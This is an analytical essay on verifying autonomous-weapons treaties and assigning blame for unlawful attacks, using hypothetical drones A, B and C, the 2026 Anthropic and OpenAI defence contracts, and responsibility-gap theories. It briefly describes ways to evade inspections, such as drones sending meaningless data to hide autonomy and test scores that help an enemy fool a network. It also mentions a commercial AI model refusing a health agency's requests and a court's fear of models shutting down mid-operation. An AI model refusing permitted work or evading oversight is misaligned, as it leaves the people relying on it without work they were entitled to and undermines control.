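An inspector could check whether a drone has a radio receiver or a fibre-optic cable. If it has neither, nobody can approve its attacks in flight, so it is either autonomous or aimed at a target that someone chose before launch. A rule could require every armed drone to carry a working link, which inspectors could check without seeing any code, but the link would prove only that approval was possible. An enemy listening for radio signals during an attack could notice that a drone sent back no video. That wouldn't prove the drone was autonomous, because someone might have guided it through a cable that gives off no signal. The owner of an autonomous drone could also make it transmit meaningless data to hide this.

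### What an inspection gives away

Information that proves a targeting network complies with the rules can also help an enemy defeat the weapon. To show that B ignores buses, its owner might let inspectors test it on thousands of pictures of buses and tanks. If the results show how the network tells them apart, the inspectors' government will know how to disguise a tank. Missile inspections carry less of this risk, because knowing how many missiles a rival owns does not help much in shooting one down.

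The conflict is less severe for rules about the people operating the weapon. An inspector who reads a log of who approved an attack, and how long they took, learns something about tactics but little about the network. The same is true of limits on flying time. A ban on targeting people is also behavioural, but checking it in advance means testing the target profile, which exposes about as much as checking a technical performance standard would. How much a rule exposes therefore depends more on whether inspectors need to know what the weapon recognises than on whether the rule is behavioural or technical.

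States can protect some secrets by delaying disclosure. Under Altmann's scheme, they commit to a record now and reveal it when the operation is over. They could also delay disclosure of the neural networks in their weapons, since an army that retrains its weapons often might not mind showing a version it retired a year ago. But the new version may share most of its training data with the old one, and a pattern that fools one network often fools similar networks.

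A state can use a cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" to show that the network with a registered fingerprint gives certain scores to certain pictures, without revealing the network's parameters. These proofs take a great deal of computing, so they are more practical for a small network like B's than for a chatbot. They would not hide the scores, and an enemy with enough scores could train an imitation of the network to practise on.

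Governments have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections despite such drawbacks. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it. Neither condition clearly holds for small drones. A few hundred undeclared munitions will not decide a war, though a hidden nuclear arsenal might, and each side already learns something about the other's drones from those it captures. Undetected cheating could do more harm if it involved large autonomous swarms.

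A treaty without much verification may still be worth having. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which include no compliance measures. But those weapons were of fairly little use to armies, whereas autonomy may be very useful. Altmann quotes a US commission on AI and national security, which judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" and recommended work on ways to make it verifiable.

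### Checks by AI suppliers

A company that supplies AI to an army might see more than any foreign inspector. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War demanded that the company drop both limits and allow all lawful uses. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He also said that the department had declined an offer of joint research to improve reliability.

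The limit on autonomous weapons was a promise by the customer, and Anthropic had no way to check whether the customer kept it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes it as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model. The military version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told another court it had no "kill switch" either.

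OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes contractual and technical limits. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government.

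| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Technical limit | None that Anthropic could enforce after deployment | Cloud only, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
| What the supplier can see | No direct view of use | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI |
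| Remedy for a breach | Mainly contractual | OpenAI can end the contract |

Anthropic's limit on use was broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI says that using its technology to direct autonomous weapons is one of its "red lines", but the contract wording it published prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment and does not ban autonomous weapons, so that wording may forbid very little. OpenAI also says that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, even if the government later changes them, but the published text gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing.

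OpenAI's technical limits are the more substantial part of its agreement. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so cloud-only access keeps OpenAI's models out of a weapon that must work alone. But OpenAI seems to go too far in concluding that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, on the grounds that these would need a model on the device. While the link works, a cloud model could analyse a drone's video, select a target and order the attack, and the weapon would be autonomous even though the model ran elsewhere. OpenAI's classifiers would have to detect that use. Cloud-only access would also not stop someone from using a model to label training images for weapon B, whose small onboard network would then run without OpenAI's model.

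A supplier that can detect and block forbidden uses can also interrupt permitted ones. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, and an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This worry has some basis, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request even if its maker has no access to it. A commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a US public health agency in 2025, according to the Californian court's order. But OpenAI, which runs safety software on a live service, seems to have more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had.

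The legal outcome is still unsettled. In August the Californian court had struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation, but noted that the department is free to choose its suppliers. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

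Supplier checks are a weak way for states to verify each other's compliance, whoever wins. Russia has no reason to trust an American company's assurance about the American army, and it cannot see the classifiers' results. An army can also change suppliers. Defence Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If an army downloaded a model with public weights, or trained its own small network like B's, there would be no supplier to object.

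### Which methods suit which rules

The table compares what each method could establish for a state that does not trust the weapon's owner. "Model changes" covers both retraining by engineers and learning after deployment.

| Method | Human approval of each attack | Limits on area and time | Ban on targeting people | Extra tests for machine learning | Limits on model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
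| Observed trials | Can reveal a breach but not rule one out | Good for maximum flying time | Can reveal a breach but not rule one out | Weak | Weak |
| Operator logs | Best available, but only afterwards | Good, if they record position | Show what the weapon hit | No help | Only if they record the software version |
| Software inspection | Good for the copy inspected | Good for the copy inspected | Weak for large networks | Good for the copy inspected | Good for the copy inspected |
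| Fingerprints | Only if the approved version has no autonomous mode | Extend an earlier inspection | Extend an earlier inspection | Extend an earlier inspection | Best available |
| Captured drones | Suggestive | Good for battery life | Good if the network survives | Good if the software survives | Good with a register of fingerprints |
| Limits on processors or communications | A missing link shows that nobody could approve in flight | No help without a battery limit | No help | A weak processor rules out large networks | No help |
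| Supplier checks | Only with technical access, and hard for a rival to trust | Little help | Only with technical access | Can confirm that the supplier's model is in use | Only for the supplier's own model |

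## Who answers for an unlawful attack under each kind of rule

Even when a log or a recovered network shows what happened in an attack, someone must still decide who is to blame. Suppose a commander sends weapon B to hunt tanks over farmland for thirty minutes, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. Engineers had retrained the weapon's network five days earlier to recognise tanks under camouflage nets, and the bus was carrying luggage under a net on its roof. The Asser Institute research note *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* uses a very similar example.

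Nobody meant to kill the passengers. Whether anyone answers for their deaths depends on who brings the case, because each kind of case requires different proof.

| Route | What the accuser has to prove | Main difficulty with the bus |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by the operator or commander | A prohibited attack that was this person's act, with intent and knowledge | Everyone intended to hit a tank |
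| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, which the commander had reason to know of and failed to prevent or punish | A munition cannot commit a crime |
| State responsibility | A breach of an international duty by someone who acted for the state | An honest mistake may not be a breach |
| War crime by a developer | A contribution to the crime, with the required state of mind | The developer was far away and foresaw no bus |
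| Civil claim against the maker | Usually a defect that caused the harm | Immunity, and proof that the software was defective |

### When a mistake becomes a crime

The obvious charge is the war crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the Rome Statute, which requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, that foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk does not meet this requirement.

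Test results can make it hard to tell whether a commander took a risk or knew the outcome. Suppose the commander has read that B's network mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If errors are independent and no tanks are nearby, the chance that B attacks a passing civilian vehicle is about 10 per cent when ten go by and 87 per cent when 200 do. With ten vehicles, the commander took a risk, which the ICC would not punish. With 200, the commander knew that B would probably attack civilians, but could still reply that such an attack was not certain and that the aim was to find a tank. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack might fit better, because it depends on whether the commander knew that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Because guilt depends on knowledge, a commander who never reads the test report is harder to convict than one who does, which is an awkward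 result.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) identifies two further weaknesses in criminal law. States have no common international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and neglecting precautions is not in itself a crime. Indiscriminate attack and neglect of precautions are the accusations that best fit the bus example.

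Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant caused the explosion. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) notes that an attack caused by a system's failure may not count as the user's act. Causation would probably depend on what the user or developer could foresee, which may be impossible to establish if nobody can explain the network's choice. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to whether people understood the risks and supervised the weapon. But the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, warns that even a lower standard of intent would often not be enough, because automation changes the conditions in which operators make judgements.

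If a supervisor saw the bus and failed to press the stop button, their criminal liability could depend on which treaty the court applies. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that inaction seems to make someone liable for a crime only if the crime requires a particular result. Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so the supervisor's inaction could qualify. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to direct an attack against civilians whatever the result, so the supervisor might not be liable under it.

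### Commanders and their subordinates

A commander can also be liable for a subordinate's crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that this doctrine fails for fully autonomous weapons because a machine has no criminal intent, its commander may get no warning and be unable to stop it in time, and punishing it would be pointless.

Comparing weapon B to a subordinate is strained because, with its frozen network, it is more like a shell than a soldier, and a gunner's responsibility does not depend on whether the shell committed a crime. Command responsibility suits weapon C better because C's operator is a subordinate. But an operator who honestly believed that the bus was a tank has probably committed no crime for the commander to answer for.

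The doctrine's test of knowledge is still useful. A commander has reason to know of a crime after receiving information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would count as a warning about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. For weapon B, it should count as a warning about every copy, because they all have the same parameters. A commander would find it much harder to excuse a second attack on a bus than the first. But if engineers retrained the network between the two attacks, the commander could claim that the warning applied only to the old version.

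### States and manufacturers

State responsibility avoids many of these problems because it does not depend on finding a guilty individual. According to Bo and colleagues, it requires a breach of an international duty and a link between the breach and the state. An army officer's conduct provides that link. State responsibility does not generally require proof of fault, though a particular duty may. States also have duties while developing a weapon, so neglecting a weapons review could be a breach before the weapon is used.

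If the army breached a duty, the state must stop the breach, offer assurances against repetition where needed, and make full reparation. It is hard to show that hitting the bus was a breach and not an accident, since the state can say it directed the attack at a tank. Someone must also bring the claim. If the passengers were citizens of the state that killed them, no other state has lost citizens. Other states can still object to breaches of duties owed to the whole international community, but they have less reason to do so.

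The passengers' families could try suing the army or the weapon's maker. Human Rights Watch examined American law, which is generally friendly to people who sue, and found that the military is immune from claims over combat and events abroad. Contractors share much of this immunity. A maker is also protected if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the maker did not conceal a known danger. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, courts rejected claims against the US government and the maker of the ship's air-defence system under these rules.

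Even if immunity did not apply, the families would have to prove a defect. A car whose brakes fail is plainly faulty, but a weapon that kills civilians may have worked as designed, because IHL allows some incidental deaths. The families could argue that a safer design was available, but they would need expensive experts and test results that may be secret.

No-fault compensation, which some countries use for vaccine injuries, would require claimants to prove only that the harm occurred. Human Rights Watch doubts that governments would agree to it and objects that payment without blame is not accountability. The objection is valid, but many victims' families might prefer prompt payment to a trial that probably won't happen. Having to pay for all such harm would also give an army a reason to test its weapons.

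### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) poses a philosophical version of this problem that does not depend on any court's rules. He starts from the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and argues that killing people when no one is responsible treats them like vermin. He then imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers three candidates who might be to blame.

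- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns and chooses for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** Officers accept responsibility for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be answering for decisions that someone or something else made.
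- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. An army can still hold the officer responsible for everything the weapon does, but that is unfair to the officer, and not doing so wrongs the people the weapon kills.

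This argument depends heavily on the machine making its own decisions. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. That would cover weapon A and probably B, since both select targets by fixed rules, even if nobody can read B's. A weapon that rewrote its own target profile would come closer to his imagined aircraft, although learning alone does not give a machine reasons or values.

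Sparrow also sees a version of the problem in systems like weapon C. He describes a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for an attack if the marking is wrong. A confirm button therefore does not settle who is responsible if the person pressing it has to rely on the machine's classification of the target.

Human Rights Watch's legal version of the accountability gap covers a wider range of weapons, because people can escape liability for a simple machine as well as an intelligent one. Human Rights Watch added in a 2025 report that operators cannot predict or prevent harmful results from a network they do not understand. States including Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala raised the accountability gap at a UN meeting in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

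### Replies to the gap

Some philosophers deny that responsibility disappears. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". On this view, the commander who sends B over a road and the engineers who trained it remain responsible for what they did, and talking about the machine's choices distracts from their own.

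Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to distribute responsibility. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay on a technology-ethics site, points out that the law has long had doctrines for people who use others to do wrong, and could adapt them to machines. A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for a weapon's mistakes. Consent would make this fairer to the officer, but the agreement might become a formality if no one ever enforced it.

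The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Bo discusses, replies instead that a soldier who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank commits no crime either, so autonomous weapons make matters worse only if they leave a larger responsibility gap than soldiers do. He expects the weapons to make fewer such mistakes than soldiers.

The comparison with human error is a useful reminder that courts do not now punish every wrongful death in war. But Bo answers that an existing accountability gap is not a reason to accept a new one, and that the two gaps are hard to compare because human and machine errors are often linked and increasingly difficult to separate. Armies also publish too little about human mistakes for Heller to have a baseline. A mistake in B's network is also present in every copy, while a soldier's honest mistake usually doesn't spread to other soldiers.

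For weapons like A and B, the gap in moral responsibility looks small. Most people would agree that a commander does wrong by sending B down a busy road without asking what it might mistake for a tank. The legal gap is larger, because that commander may not have committed a crime that a court can try. New duties could narrow the legal gap by making the careless decision a breach, whether or not anyone intended to hit the bus.

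### Tracking and tracing

For such duties to be fair, they should fall on people who have real control over the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions, tracking and tracing, that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The "system" can include people and procedures as well as the machine. A correct result is not enough, because the system must also respond properly if the facts change. For weapon B, this means roughly that

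- if the vehicle were a tank that the army may lawfully attack, B would attack it;
- if the vehicle were a bus, B would leave it alone, across a wide range of surroundings.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its usual pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Weapon B made a similar mistake if it reacted to the net on the bus.

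Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for having decided to drink and drive.

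It matters that one person meets both requirements. Suppose B's engineers know the new network reacts to nets but think avoiding buses is the commander's job. The commander accepts that job but believes the network recognises only tanks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this kind of split leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody is trying to misuse the weapon.

The two conditions support both kinds of rule. An army could improve tracking by training a better network or by keeping B away from buses, much as separate lanes can keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. Tracing requires commanders to understand the network's weaknesses, which they can hardly do unless engineers test for them. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March talks in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots said that accountability depends on meaningful human control and welcomed measures to help users understand how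 a weapon functions.

But meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. A commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot spare civilians may meet them and still be guilty of a war crime. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons the weapon should respond to or how reliably, so two people who accept them could still disagree about the bus.

### The bus under a behavioural rule

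Suppose a treaty allows autonomous weapons to operate only within fixed limits on time and area, where no civilians are present, and with a supervisor who can stop them. Investigators would start with the commander. They would compare the launch order with the log of B's flight, check the date of the latest pictures of the farmland, and ask how many munitions the supervisor was watching.

They might find that the time limit was thirty minutes and that B hit the bus after forty-one, that the area contained a bus route, or that one supervisor was responsible for forty munitions. Each would be a breach, and they could prove it without knowing anything about neural networks. The breach of the time limit would also be clearly linked to the deaths, because the passengers would have lived if B had stopped searching after thirty minutes.

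The state would be responsible for the breach. It could normally prosecute the commander only if its own law already made the breach an offence, as Canada's does for landmines. Such an offence could cover a careless launch without requiring proof that the commander wanted to kill civilians.

The same approach works for weapon A. Suppose it destroys a lorry carrying a civilian weather radar, because the radar's signals fit the stored description. Investigators would ask whether the commander had checked the area for civilian radars and kept to the limits.

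For weapon C, a behavioural rule would have to cover attacks that a person approves. Investigators would then look at how long the operator took to approve the attack, what the screen showed, and whether the operator could have checked another source. An operator who approved the attack in four seconds without opening a recent picture could have breached a duty to supervise.

An operator who approved an unlawful attack may have done what the army taught. If the screen showed a blurred vehicle in a box labelled "tank", and the previous 200 boxes had been right, few people would have refused. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A rule under which investigators examine only the last person to touch the controls would repeat this mistake. They should also examine who set the pace of approvals and who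 decided what the screen would show.

Behavioural rules can also leave nobody at fault. Perhaps the commander had pictures from that morning, kept to the limits and assigned an attentive supervisor, but a closed bridge sent the bus on a detour and B attacked before anyone could stop it. The retraining that made B react to nets would not breach any limit on time, area or supervision, so the engineers might never have to explain it.

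### The bus under a technical rule

Suppose the treaty instead requires new tests after every update, training data suited to the place of use, and no learning after deployment. Investigators would begin with the people who retrained, tested and approved the network. They would compare the fingerprint of the version B carried with that of the approved version, to find out whether anyone had tested B's version. They would also check whether the training pictures included buses with luggage on their roofs. If the parameters changed again during the flight, that would suggest forbidden learning, but B would have to transmit evidence of the change before exploding.

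If B also transmitted its last picture, *x*, investigators could show both versions of the network the same bus. With *θ* for the parameters and *t* for the threshold, as before, the retraining made the difference if

*f*(*x*, *θ*ₒₗ𝒹) < *t* ≤ *f*(*x*, *θ*ₙₑ𝓌)

The old network would have ignored the bus, but the new one classified it as a tank. Investigators can rarely test a human mistake this way, because they cannot put a soldier back on the same road with only last week's training. Bo and colleagues similarly think digital records could help investigators, although it is hard to explain what a network does. Comparing the two networks would identify the update as a cause of the mistake, but would not show that anyone could have foreseen the mistake.

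It would be easy to establish that a test was missing, but harder to establish that the training data was unsuitable, because no collection of pictures includes every kind of bus. Developers could say that they followed the standard and that it did not mention roof luggage.

The commander's position would be much easier to defend. If the new version had passed its tests, the commander could point to the certificate and say that judging the network was the testers' job. That defence should fail if the certificate covered only open country without civilians, but a purely technical rule might not require anyone to enforce this condition in the field. Human Rights Watch warns of a moral hazard: operators may take more risks with autonomous weapons because they expect programmers and manufacturers to be held responsible.

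Technical rules can also spread blame so widely that nobody bears much of it. One company may have collected the training images, another labelled them and a third trained the original network, before army engineers retrained it and a contractor tested it. Each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless on its own. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring one named officer to approve each version, receive the test results and state where commanders may use it. That officer would be a good candidate to satisfy the tracing condition, provided they had the skill and authority to refuse approval.

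| Weapon and what it destroys | Examined under a behavioural rule | Examined under a technical rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: lorry with a civilian weather radar | The commander, on flight time, area and checks for civilian radars | Nobody, because A uses no machine learning |
| B: bus with a net on its roof | The commander and supervisor, on limits, pictures of the area and ability to stop B | Engineers, testers and data suppliers, on the update, tests and training pictures |
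| C: the same bus, after an operator confirms | The operator and commander, if the rule covers approved attacks | The same people as for B, but perhaps not the operator |

### Cases so far

Bo wrote in May 2025 that no one had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Predictions about how courts would divide the blame therefore rely on analogies with aircraft, self-driving cars and ordinary military mistakes.

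Bo quotes the researchers Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone in a chain of military targeting decisions can blame someone else. The person who prepares a target may feel pressure from the commander to give a low estimate of civilian deaths, while the commander believes the information was sound. Either can then blame the deaths on flawed intelligence. Using AI would add suppliers and data labellers to that chain.

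The Pentagon's still unpublished investigation of the Minab school strike could show how one military divides responsibility when software helps choose a target. Because people approved that strike, it is closer to weapon C than to weapon B. If the investigators blame only the officer who gave the final approval, they will leave out the analysts who reportedly noticed that the site had changed and the people responsible for updating the database.
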